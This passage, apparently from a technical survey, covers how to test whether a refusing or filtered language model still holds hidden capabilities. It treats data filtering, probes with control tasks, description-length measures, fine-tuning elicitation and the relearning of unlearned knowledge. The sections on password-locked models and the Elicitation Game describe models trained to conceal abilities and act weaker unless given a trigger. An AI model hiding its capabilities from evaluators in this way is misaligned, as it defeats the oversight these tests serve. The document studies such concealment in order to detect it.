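To separate facts from skills, the researchers also wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the summaries. The filtered models did well when given the summary. They lacked the facts but had learned from the rest of their training data how to find an answer in a text and use it. A model that lacks dangerous facts can therefore still use them if a search tool provides them. Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models reduced this ability, but no combination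 of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

Scores on such tests can also rise for reasons other than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, expecting this to make the real facts harder to learn, but the scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological terms to guess better.

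O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works for everything. When other researchers removed insulting and otherwise harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing such text than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not tendencies such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge. If they are right, the Lisbon argument applies to a fairly wide range of scientific facts but not to such tendencies.

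### Teaching a model to refuse what it does not know

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and filtered medicine out of the training data word by word, so that a document about farming could stay in without its sentence on vaccines. In one version, the model could read the medical words but was not trained to predict them. A stricter version, called token removal, also replaced those words with a meaningless placeholder. The resulting models scored near chance on medical exam questions but about as well as models trained on unfiltered data on unrelated subjects.

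These models did not refuse to answer medical questions. One replied that bullying, peer pressure and social media can contribute to botulism, a form of food poisoning. Another recommended regular cleaning of the lungs to prevent cancer. Developers who want such a model to abstain have to train it to.

Some researchers had expected difficulty in teaching a model to refuse questions about a subject filtered from its training data. They reasoned that a model must know a subject to recognise it. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests. On new questions, the model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

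Rathi and Radford suggest that a model with token removal only has to tell words it has trained on from words it has not. Their probes gave some support for this. The filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models apparently recognised medicine as unfamiliar without knowing much about it.

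A refusal of this kind is better evidence of missing knowledge than Model G's, because it depends on the subject being unfamiliar, and the model has usually learned little about unfamiliar subjects. Such refusals may also suit Model S, whose training data contained few words from outside its invoices. But the effect depends on how the developers filtered the data.

### Seven thousand times the computing, or a short novel

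Rathi and Radford report that token removal slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold in their largest model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that a filtered model of one billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers (about 75,000 English words) to reach the level of an unfiltered one. The two figures measure different things, though they seem to contradict each other.

The 7,000-fold figure describes how little medicine the model picked up during its original training. Let *C*<sub>f</sub> be the computing used to train the filtered model, and let *L* be its loss on medical text, which is high because it predicts that text badly. An unfiltered model can reach the same poor loss with a much smaller amount of computing, *C*<sub>u</sub>. The slowdown is

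*C*<sub>f</sub> / *C*<sub>u</sub>.

A slowdown of 7,000 therefore means the filtered model was as bad at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For models trained in the study's way, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, so that unfiltered model would have about 20 million weights instead of 1.8 billion. The filtered model was not trained 7,000 times longer, and the figure does not measure how much compute it would take to teach it medicine afterwards.

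Such ratios become very large because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, an invented but plausible exponent, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss only 56% higher.

The figure of 0.10 million tokens refers to fine-tuning after the original training. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most strongly medical documents from the training text, up to a fifth of its tokens, and trained a model on the rest. They then fine-tuned that model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until its loss on other PubMed papers matched that of a model trained on the unfiltered text. They did the same with several other defences.

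| Model of about one billion weights | PubMed tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then suppression after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token removal | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 |

The type of filter explains part of the difference, since the 7,000-fold figure is for token removal and the 0.10 million is for document filtering. On Rathi and Radford's measure, document filtering produced only about a 30-fold slowdown, so token removal looked more than 200 times as effective. In Glarou and Jaggi's fine-tuning test, it was only about twice as effective, and in Rathi and Radford's own fine-tuning test, on a larger model, it was roughly nine times as effective. Two filters can therefore differ greatly in their effect on training from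 scratch but only modestly in how much fine-tuning a model needs to catch up.

The 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning are unlikely to have taught the filtered model medicine, since the filter had removed around 4 billion of the roughly 21 billion tokens in the full training text. The model may already have had some of the knowledge. According to Rathi and Radford's classifier, only about 23% of documents in the same collection contained no medical words, so a filter that removes whole documents leaves many scattered medical fragments behind. The comparison also favoured the filtered model, because it had been fine-tuned on PubMed papers, which have a distinctive style, and the unfiltered model that set the target had not. A fairer test would fine-tune both models.

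This also helps explain why O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. Their test measured knowledge of particular facts, which a model does not gain by learning to write like a medical journal. The two studies are not directly comparable, because their models were larger and the subject was different, but lowering loss on a type of text is clearly much easier than learning to answer questions correctly.

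For the last row of the table, Glarou and Jaggi filtered the data and also interrupted the original training every 50 steps to push the model's weights in the direction that made it worse at predicting medical documents. This raised the number of tokens needed from 0.10 million to 2.09 million, with little effect on general text but noticeably worse performance in biology. The increase was larger in bigger models, rising from about threefold in a model of 113 million weights to twentyfold in the largest. They used only one original training run for each model, and they note that 2.09 million tokens is still small, about 0.01% of what the model had trained on.

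The suppressed model needed twenty times as much medical text as a model trained without the same documents, but it can't have lacked twenty times as many facts. Its training had evidently made medicine harder to learn. The amount of training needed to restore an ability can therefore reflect difficulty in learning as well as missing knowledge. Model S has had no training of this kind. Its data taught it to give a fixed reply to questions about geography, but did nothing to make geography harder to learn than it would be for any small network trained only on invoices.

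## Probing for competence behind a refusal

Even without records of how an abstaining model was trained, anyone with its weights can run it on questions it refuses and look for the answers in its activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes, and Jain and colleagues used them to find letter counts that their fine-tuned models no longer reported.

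### Building a probe

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether an invoice model has learned any geography. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose 30 countries from each of Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe. Write ten questions about each country's capital, and label each question with the country's continent.
2. Run all 1,200 questions through the model without changing its weights. Record the activations at every layer, usually at the last position in the prompt.
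3. For each layer, train a linear classifier on most of the questions. It computes softmax(*Ah* + *b*), where *h* is the list of activations and training sets the numbers in *A* and *b*.
4. Test each classifier on the questions left out of its training.

The labels are continents because a classifier can only output classes included in its training data. If the inspector held Portugal out for testing, a probe with one class per capital could never output "Lisbon". To test for knowledge of capitals more directly, the inspector could train the probe to classify the correct answer as yes or no for questions such as "Is Lisbon the capital of Portugal?" and "Is Lisbon the capital of Spain?", and then test it on new countries.

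Guessing gives 25% accuracy on continents. Suppose the probe scores 94% on Model S, whose training data didn't include continents. If every country appears in both the probe's training and test questions, the probe can learn the 120 country-continent pairings by itself. It only needs some trace of the country's name from Model S, which the layers may well pass along.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to detect when a probe is memorising answers. A control task uses the same inputs and the same set of answers as the real task, but gives each word an answer chosen at random. The model cannot have learned these pairings, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

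"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

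The largest probe gained only a tenth of a point on the real task, but it could memorise nearly all the random labels, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

Control tasks have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that they don't resemble real language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in a control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe scored 74% on the control task, which made it look the least selective, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite.

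A control also has to match the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed states at different points in a model's written reasoning, where position alone hinted at the right label. One of its controls therefore assigned random labels by position, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. For the geography probe, the likely shortcut is the country's name, so the inspector should assign each country a random continent.

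### Measuring the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard a probe has to work as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to shorten the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

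*L* = *t*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *K* − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(labels in block *i* + 1 | activations for block *i* + 1),

where *t*<sub>1</sub> is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of classes, and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability given by the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. With four continents, a label costs 2 bits when the probe is guessing and about 0.15 bits when it gives the right continent a probability of 90%. A probe that finds a simple pattern early will make the total short. One that has to memorise each country separately will make it long, even if it ends up just as accurate.

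In ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a probe scored 93.7% on parts of speech and 96.3% on a control task with random labels. Judged by accuracy, the layer seems to contain more information about the random labels than about grammar, but the description length was 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy ranked the two tasks incorrectly for eight of them, while description length ranked them correctly for all ten.

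### Untrained networks and plain text

Even a network with random weights can give a probe useful features, because its layers still mix information from different words. Hewitt and Liang's probes reached 96.6% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo's second layer and 96.3% with an untrained version. Selectivity differed more, at 31.4 for the trained network and 20.6 for the untrained one.

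Voita and Titov found something similar when probing for the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject and verb. Encoding the labels took 175 kilobits using representations without context, 106 using randomly weighted layers on top of them, and 74 using ELMo's trained first layer. So most of the saving came from mixing in context, which random weights could do, and only the last 32 kilobits came from training.

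A probe may also score well just from the wording of a question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to detect whether questions concerned events after a model's training data ended. It was right 98.2% of the time, but a classifier using only the text reached about 95%, mainly from the years mentioned. The probe beat the best prompt-only classifier by about 3 percentage points or less at predicting whether the model's answers would be correct, and by 7.4 points at predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. So a probe may detect the decision to refuse much more easily than any competence behind it.

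For a model like G, an untrained network is too weak a control, because general training teaches a model a lot about language and some of that could help a probe with geography. Probing a never-trained control, here a similar model trained on text without geography, shows how much this general knowledge helps.

### A worked example

All the figures in this table are invented. The probe's training and test questions cover the same countries in the first two columns of results and different countries in the last. Sending the labels without a probe would take 2,400 bits.

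| Network | Real continents | Random continents | Bits to send real labels | Real continents, new countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 94% | 93% | 1,150 | 34% |
| Model G | 97% | 86% | 460 | 90% |
| Untrained network | 93% | 93% | 1,170 | 33% |
| General model trained without geography | 95% | 90% | 900 | 45% |

The probe's raw accuracy on geography is about the same for Models S and G, which suggests that they hold similar knowledge, but the random-label results show that the probe could have got nearly all of its score on Model S by memorising. The number of bits supports the same conclusion.

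On new countries, Model S scores 34%, which isn't evidence of knowledge because the untrained network scores 33%. Both beat the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the spelling of some names hints at the continent, as with those ending in "-stan". Model G scores 90%, twice what the general model without geography achieves, so it has very probably learned where countries are. That makes it more likely that it also knows their capitals, but the probe doesn't measure this.

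An inspector might find evidence of multiplication in Model S by training a probe to predict one digit of the product from the model's activations on invoices, where it has to multiply. The inspector would then test the probe on bare questions that Model S refuses, such as "What is 14 times 3.25?" If the probe predicted the digit on these questions but failed on an untrained network, Model S would appear to be calculating the product before refusing.

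### Answers that a model contains but does not use

A well-controlled probe can still find information that does not affect the model's reply. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model questions with two possible answers and told it not to reveal the correct one. A linear probe recovered the withheld answer perfectly, while the model gave it 0% of the time. The probe did no better on tasks that the model performed, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. Its score therefore does not indicate whether the model will use an answer.

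*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for concepts that a prompt tells the model not to mention. Probes could still detect the concepts. In one comparison, which used activations at the last position, they detected them better than with matched prompts that left the concept out.

In both studies, the instruction to withhold something was in the prompt, and the weights stayed the same. Model G's refusal instead comes from changes to its weights, which could have damaged its ability to answer as well as hidden it.

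### A secret that returned after one training step

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) studied models whose weights had changed. They trained a small transformer to recite a secret sentence, then edited the attention head that mattered most for reciting it. The probability of the secret fell from 100% to about 0.01%, but a probe could still distinguish the secret from other text with 100% accuracy. Four of the five published unlearning methods they tried also suppressed the secret, but none of the five lowered the probe's score.

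After the edit that was quickest to reverse, one step of training on the secret brought its probability back above 90%. Other edits took two or three steps. The unedited model, which had never lost the secret, took two steps by the same count, so such small differences mean little. Rupa and Andy give no figure for a model that had never learned the secret, but they used a randomly initialised network as a control when training on background text that omitted the secret. Over 50 steps, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3% in the edited model and below 2% in the control.

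The perfect probe score is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only one secret, a probe can succeed by telling one string from another. Rupa and Andy therefore trained a model on nine secrets. They fitted the probe to some of them and tested it on a held-out one, so it had to rely on something that memorised texts have in common. They then suppressed the secrets, either by editing weights or by distilling the model towards a "clean" teacher. The teacher was trained on the same opening words with a different continuation each time, so it had no fixed text to memorise.

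| Model | Probability of reciting the secrets | Probe accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 100% |
| After weight editing | 0.008% | 100% |
| After distillation from the clean teacher | 0.003% | 92% |
| Clean teacher | 0.0007% | 66% |

The clean teacher is the never-trained control. The distilled model recites the secrets about as rarely as the teacher does, yet the probe is far more accurate on it. The distilled model started from the original's weights, which probably explains the remaining trace. However, the probe only detects that the model has memorised a text, so the 92% does not show that the secret itself is still there.

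Rupa and Andy ran similar tests on Pythia-70M, a language model that can recite well-known software licences. They measured how much more accurately the probe distinguished memorised texts from paraphrases than one set of paraphrases from another. Averaged over the layers, the difference was 32 percentage points in the trained model and 19 in an untrained one, so random weights could account for more than half of the trained model's result. But the pattern across layers was very different in the two models. In the last layer, the difference was 24 points in the trained model and slightly negative in the untrained one.

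They then removed the probe's direction from the activations of one layer. The difference at that layer fell from 64 points to 16, but the model went on reciting the licences. The probability it gave to each word or part of a word fell by at most about 11%. The probe had evidently found a sign of memorisation that the model hardly used for reciting.

### Classes that a narrow classifier never learned

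Probes often succeed on categories that were not in a network's training data. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on small photographs in ten categories, then probed each layer for ten other categories. The probes usually worked best at a layer well before the output. Beyond that layer, the networks compressed their representations into roughly as many dimensions as there were training categories, and accuracy on the new categories fell. This compression began earlier in networks trained on fewer categories. A specialist's last layers may therefore be a poor place to look for out-of-scope abilities.

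Not every network loses much accuracy on new categories in its later layers. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 probes. In 39 of the networks, probes on the layer before the output were less than 80% as accurate on new categories as probes on the best layer. In four, they were at least 95% as accurate. Spreading 10,000 training images over 100 categories instead of 10 made the loss much smaller. Varying the images by cropping and flipping them also reduced it.

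Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, analyse mathematically which new classes a two-layer network can separate after a single training step on two other classes. Let *β* be the input direction that training has linked to the difference between the two training classes, and let *μ* be the average input of a new class. The product *β*<sup>T</sup>*μ* is large when the new class lies far along that direction and zero when it lies at right angles to it. Two new classes become easier to separate if their values of *β*<sup>T</sup>*μ* are large and have opposite signs, and harder if the signs are the same.

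For example, a network that has learned to tell 0 from 1 might also separate the letters O and I, but group O with Q. If an input is unrelated to the training classes, *β*<sup>T</sup>*μ* is close to zero and the learned features don't help. The network's random starting features remain, which is another reason to compare it with an untrained one. Real networks train for many steps, so this account can only be a rough guide. But Yoo and colleagues also found in experiments on photographs that adding related training classes improved the grouping of new ones, while adding unrelated classes did not.

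A probe can succeed on new classes even if the network could not already name them, because the probe learns the classes from labelled examples, using features from the network that make them easy to learn. Similarly, the features in Cireşan and colleagues' digit networks made letters easier to learn.

### Why a failed probe does not show that an ability is absent

A probe that beats all its controls is good evidence that the model contains some structure related to the task, but a failed probe doesn't show that the structure is absent. The information might be in another layer, at another position in the prompt, or in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. For example, *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) reports that small weights near the output of an image classifier suppress features that help to tell known classes from unknown ones, so detection improves when it also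 uses the features from before those weights.

Rupa and Andy show that a probe can miss something a model has memorised. They fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it could recite a new secret, giving each part of it an average probability of more than 74%. A probe trained to recognise texts memorised in pre-training scored 50% on the new secret at nearly every layer, no better than guessing. The model had apparently memorised the secret in a way the probe had not learned to detect.

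Rupa and Andy also found that a very low probe score can be misleading. They trained Pythia-70M to make memorised and ordinary texts look alike along the direction a probe reads. In one test, a new probe then got 0% of its answers right at the deepest layer, which an inspector might take as proof of erasure. But a probe that is always wrong on a yes-or-no question becomes perfect if someone reverses its answers. They therefore use whichever is higher, the accuracy or 100% minus the accuracy. This correction raises the average score of a useless probe to about 66% when there are only seven texts, so they compare the result with probes trained on shuffled labels.

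The same training also failed to hide the texts from a probe that averaged the activations over all positions instead of reading only the last one. That probe was up to 95.5% accurate in the middle layers. When Rupa and Andy extended the training to these averages, a linear probe's accuracy in the middle layers fell to about 55%, close to chance, but the best of eight kinds of classifier still reached 79%.

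## Fine-tuning as a test of hidden capability

A probe can find an answer in a model's activations even if the model has no way of using that answer. Fine-tuning is a more direct test of what the model can do. The tester trains the model on a task it declines and measures how much training it needs to do the task well.

The test has four steps:

1. Collect examples of an out-of-scope task with correct answers, and set some aside for scoring.
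2. Fine-tune separate copies of the specialist on increasing amounts of the other examples, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.
3. Score each copy on the examples set aside.
4. Repeat the procedure with a never-trained control, and compare how much data the two models need to reach the same score.

The control is essential because models learn some tasks quickly. Suppose Model S can tell messages written in capitals from ordinary ones after fine-tuning on 50 examples. If the control also needs 50, Model S has learned an easy task. But if the control needs 5,000, the weights of Model S must already have supported most of the ability.

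Another control can help show where a head start comes from. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech-recognition models on one language and then abruptly switched them to another. A model switched from German to French soon seemed to have lost its German. It predicted the next piece of German text correctly 25.9% of the time, barely above the 25.4% it scored when shuffled input replaced the speech.

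Models with this history still relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never learned it. Experience with a similar language might explain some of this advantage, so the researchers also tested models whose first language was a related one, such as English instead of German. The models that had learned the language itself were still faster. Much of their advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced their earliest layers with those of a model without that history. But a 14% advantage is small, so the models had lost most of what they needed to relearn.

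### Measuring elicitation in bits

The number of training examples is a crude measure, because an example may be a single letter or a page of program code. Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much information about the task a model takes from the examples. Training begins with one pass through *n* examples. Let ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> be the model's loss on example *i* just before it trains on that example, and let *L*<sub>test</sub> be the finished model's average loss on new examples. The loss is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Excess description length, or EDL, is

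EDL = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> − *L*<sub>test</sub>).

Each term shows how much worse the model did on a fresh example than the finished model would do.

Suppose the out-of-scope task is to sort customers' messages into complaints, questions, orders and thanks. A model that guesses gives the correct label a probability of 25%, which is a loss of 2 bits. Model G's loss is 2.0 bits on the first message, 0.4 on the second and 0.2 on every later one, and its final test loss is also 0.2. Its EDL is

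(2.0 − 0.2) + (0.4 − 0.2) + 0 + 0 + … = 2 bits.

Model S's loss falls in a straight line from 2.0 to 0.2 bits over 1,000 messages. On average it is 0.9 bits above the final loss, so the EDL is about 900 bits. The two models end up equally good, but Model S took 450 times as much information from the examples.

The subtraction makes a large difference. Voita and Titov's description length for probes does not include it, and would give 202 bits for Model G and 1,100 for Model S. Most of Model G's 202 bits come from the 0.2 bits of uncertainty that remain on each message after training.

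A low EDL can mean either that a model already had the ability or that it learned almost nothing from fine-tuning. If someone assigned the labels at random, no model could learn to predict new ones, so the loss would stay near 2 bits and the EDL would be about 0. Donoway and colleagues use this as a check on the measurement. Model S would also have an EDL of only about 0.1 bits after ten messages, because it would have learned almost nothing by then. EDL should therefore be compared only between models that reach the same final loss.

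The test questions also need to concentrate on one ability. If only 2% of them concern French, a model that learns French from nothing and reduces its loss by 1.8 bits on each of those questions lowers its average loss by just 0.036 bits. The EDL could then be small even though the model learned a lot.

### Learning rates and refusals

EDL also depends on the training algorithm. Suppose that using a tenth of the learning rate makes both models learn ten times more slowly. Model G then spends ten messages at a loss of 2.0 and ten at 0.4, and its EDL rises from 2 to 20 bits. Model S has only reached a loss of 1.82 after 1,000 messages, so its EDL falls from 900 to about 90 bits. The ratio of their EDLs shrinks from 450 to 4.5, although neither model's initial abilities have changed. Donoway and colleagues do not regard this as a defect, because training algorithms differ in how efficiently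 they extract information. But an EDL figure is hard to interpret without the learning rate and the final loss.

Refusals cause a different problem. Donoway and colleagues distinguish the capability a task requires from its format, the form the answer must take. A specialist must stop refusing before it can give any answer in the right form. Suppose both models start by giving their refusal a probability of 99% and divide the other 1% equally among the four labels. The loss on the first message is then 8.6 bits instead of 2.0. If the refusal fades steadily over 20 messages, it adds about 66 bits to each model's EDL. Model S's EDL of 900 bits changes little, but Model G's rises from 2 to 68.

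Accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction. Model S scores 0% as long as it refuses. Once it stops refusing, it gets about 25% by guessing, even if it cannot tell a complaint from an order. A tester who sees this jump after fine-tuning on a few examples may conclude that Model S had part of the ability all along.

Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that carry the answer, or teaching the format separately. For the customers' messages, a tester could compare only the probabilities of the four labels. The original figures of 2 and 900 bits exclude the refusal in this way. The tester could also first train both models to choose among labels on an unrelated task.

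### How the pattern changes with more data

Elicitation and teaching also differ in how EDL grows as the tester adds examples. Suppose a model must learn which of four continents each of 100 countries is in, and each training question asks about a country chosen at random. Its loss on a country is 2.0 bits until it has seen that country once, and 0.2 bits afterwards. With few examples, most test questions are about countries it has not seen, so it gains little on the test. The gain per example rises as the training questions cover more countries, then falls when most questions repeat countries it has already seen.

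For *K* countries and a saving of Δ bits on each known one, Donoway and colleagues' calculation gives an expected EDL per example of about

(*K*Δ / *n*) · [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) *e*<sup>−*n*/*K*</sup>].

The table compares this with Model G's total of 2 bits, divided by the number of examples.

| Training examples | EDL per example, learning 100 countries | EDL per example, Model G |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.32 bits | 0.04 bits |
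| 179 | 0.54 bits | 0.011 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.18 bits | 0.002 bits |

A rise followed by a fall suggests teaching, while a fall from the start suggests elicitation. Donoway and colleagues report these patterns in language models with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. A tester can look for them without a never-trained control. But a model that must learn both a format and an ability may show an early fall while it picks up the format, so a tester who uses too few examples can mistake teaching for elicitation.

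### Training only a few weights

*Bits That Count* measured EDL in several families of language models, on tasks including reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. Eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to reach comparable performance. When a model was first taught multiplication, a later task changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern, which is the best evidence that prior knowledge causes this difference.

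Another way to limit how much a model can learn is to train very few of its weights. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 weights closed up to 50% of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights closed 95% of it.

If each weight takes 16 bits, 100 weights can store at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 letters of text. That is far too little to hold the knowledge for a science exam, so the frozen weights must have supplied nearly all of it. The researchers also chose the weights at random, so the choice contained no information about the task.

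The result is less striking if much of the gap came from format. A pre-trained model may score badly because it continues a question with another question instead of answering it, and changing a few weights might correct that. The 50% is also the best result, not a typical one.

Training too few weights can make the test miss an ability. Donoway and colleagues report that, in elicitation, performance drops when the EDL exceeds roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight. By that estimate, even Model G's 2 bits would need about 20 to 200 trained weights. A tester who gets a negative result with a small adapter should therefore repeat the test by training the whole network.

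### Models with a known hidden ability

In the experiments so far, when an ability appeared easily, researchers inferred that it had been hidden. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that they knew had a hidden ability. They fine-tuned a strong language model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password showed how much ability was hidden, and the researchers then tried to recover it by further training without the password.

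The tests covered programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. One good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, but MMLU needed a few hundred. The researchers suggest that a multiple-choice answer is less informative and easier to memorise than a written response. The correct choice among four options gives a guessing model only 2 bits of information, while a page of code can give it far more. The number of examples is therefore a poor basis for comparing tasks.

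Training on one subject often unlocked others. After 512 demonstrations from one part of mathematics, the models did as well across the whole subject as models trained on a mixture. The unlocking often spread even when each part had a different password. If refusals in specialists behave similarly, teaching Model G to translate French may also lead it to name capital cities, so a tester should use a fresh copy of the model for each task.

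The test worked less well with poor demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model and were often wrong, performance stayed below the score the locked model reached with the password, no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. On the task of explaining errors in code, even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model could not imitate them well. The gap almost closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate when given the password. Someone testing a specialist of unknown origin would not have access to that strong model.

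A tester may be able to recognise correct answers even when nobody can write good demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training favours the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability, but it worked badly in mathematics because the locked models rarely produced a correct solution to reward. It also failed on models locked into producing random text. Model G would presumably be just as difficult, since it gives the same refusal every time and would never earn a reward.

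The researchers also trained networks with 18 million weights from scratch to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Without the password, the networks treated half of the 32 functions as doing nothing. Some networks had the lock in their training data from the start, while others learned the whole task first and were then locked through fine-tuning. Unlocking the networks trained from scratch took two to four times as much data, though the amount was still small.

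A developer could therefore train a specialist from random weights and still leave a hidden ability in it. That ability might be somewhat harder to recover than one in a fine-tuned model. Model S is different because its training data never included the correct answers to the requests it refuses.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the abilities they hid in their models may be unusually easy to recover, probably because they had trained the models to do each task well whenever the password appeared. An ability that a general model picked up in pre-training and rarely used might take more training to recover.

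### Abilities that are harder to recover

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used a method based on circuit breakers to make models' password-locked abilities harder to reach. They compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on these models and on ordinary password-locked ones.

Prompting recovered the abilities of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but steering did not. On programming, only fine-tuning recovered what the new method had hidden, so a tester who tried only prompting and steering would have reported that the model could not program. Combining techniques seemed to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when testers have the necessary access.

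Fine-tuning is the strongest of these tests because it has recovered abilities that researchers hid by known methods, but that does not make it reliable for every ability. If the tester knows nothing about how a model came to refuse, a failed test may mean only that the fine-tuning method was unsuitable.

### How the settings change the verdict

Research on unlearning, which tries to erase particular knowledge from a model, gives the clearest evidence of how much the settings matter. *Distance Is Not Enough* used language models with one billion weights that had learned facts about invented authors. The control had never trained on those authors. Three unlearning methods then tried to erase the facts:

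- RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the unwanted material;
- NPO, which trains the model to avoid the unwanted answers;
- FRP, which deletes weights that matter more to the unwanted material than to the rest.

The researchers retrained all the models with one pass through a mixture of the erased facts and other material. The table gives each model's extraction strength, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the model can complete an answer from a shorter opening. Learning rates are multiples of the lowest one.

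| Learning rate | Control | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| 20 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

Doubling the lowest rate raises the RMU model's score to 0.461, nearly seven times the control's, which shows that the facts were hidden. A tester who tried only the lowest rate might conclude that the facts were gone, because the RMU model scores below the control there. At the highest rate, the two models look similar again, but only because retraining has damaged both. The control's general performance, for example, fell from 0.593 to 0.446.

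A fairer comparison uses the best learning rate for each model. The highest scores are then 0.611 for RMU, 0.270 for NPO and 0.207 for FRP, compared with 0.135 for the control. All three models kept some of the capability, but RMU hid far more of it than it removed.

The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights, had an equally large effect. The RMU model's score stayed at 0.035 with one common optimizer and reached 0.597 with another. The control's score didn't change with the first optimizer either. *Distance Is Not Enough* treats a setting as uninformative if no unlearned model recovers much in it, because such a setting gives no reason to think the training could have recovered anything.

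Recovery also varied with the training data. The RMU model scored 0.461 after training on a mixture of the erased facts and other material, but less than 0.04 after one pass through either alone. The erased facts alone may have provided too little training, since one pass involves only about 50 updates, so these results don't establish that recovery requires both kinds of data.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models recovered forgotten content more successfully when the retraining sentences were structured like the forgotten ones. A tester who asks "What is the full name of the author born in Mumbai?" may therefore get a different result after training on questions with the same wording than after training on an encyclopedia article. The control needs the same examples in the same wording so that the comparison doesn't confuse the effect of format with the effect of knowledge.

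Longer training eventually teaches the facts to any model, so a high score after many passes does not prove that the knowledge was hidden. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, the FRP model's score rose from 0.120 after one pass to 0.752 after ten, by which time the control had reached 0.365. Linear interpolation between the measurements suggests that the FRP model needed about 4.7 passes to reach 0.3, while the control needed about 8.6. The FRP model therefore had a head start, but a much smaller one than the RMU model, which exceeded 0.3 within a single pass.

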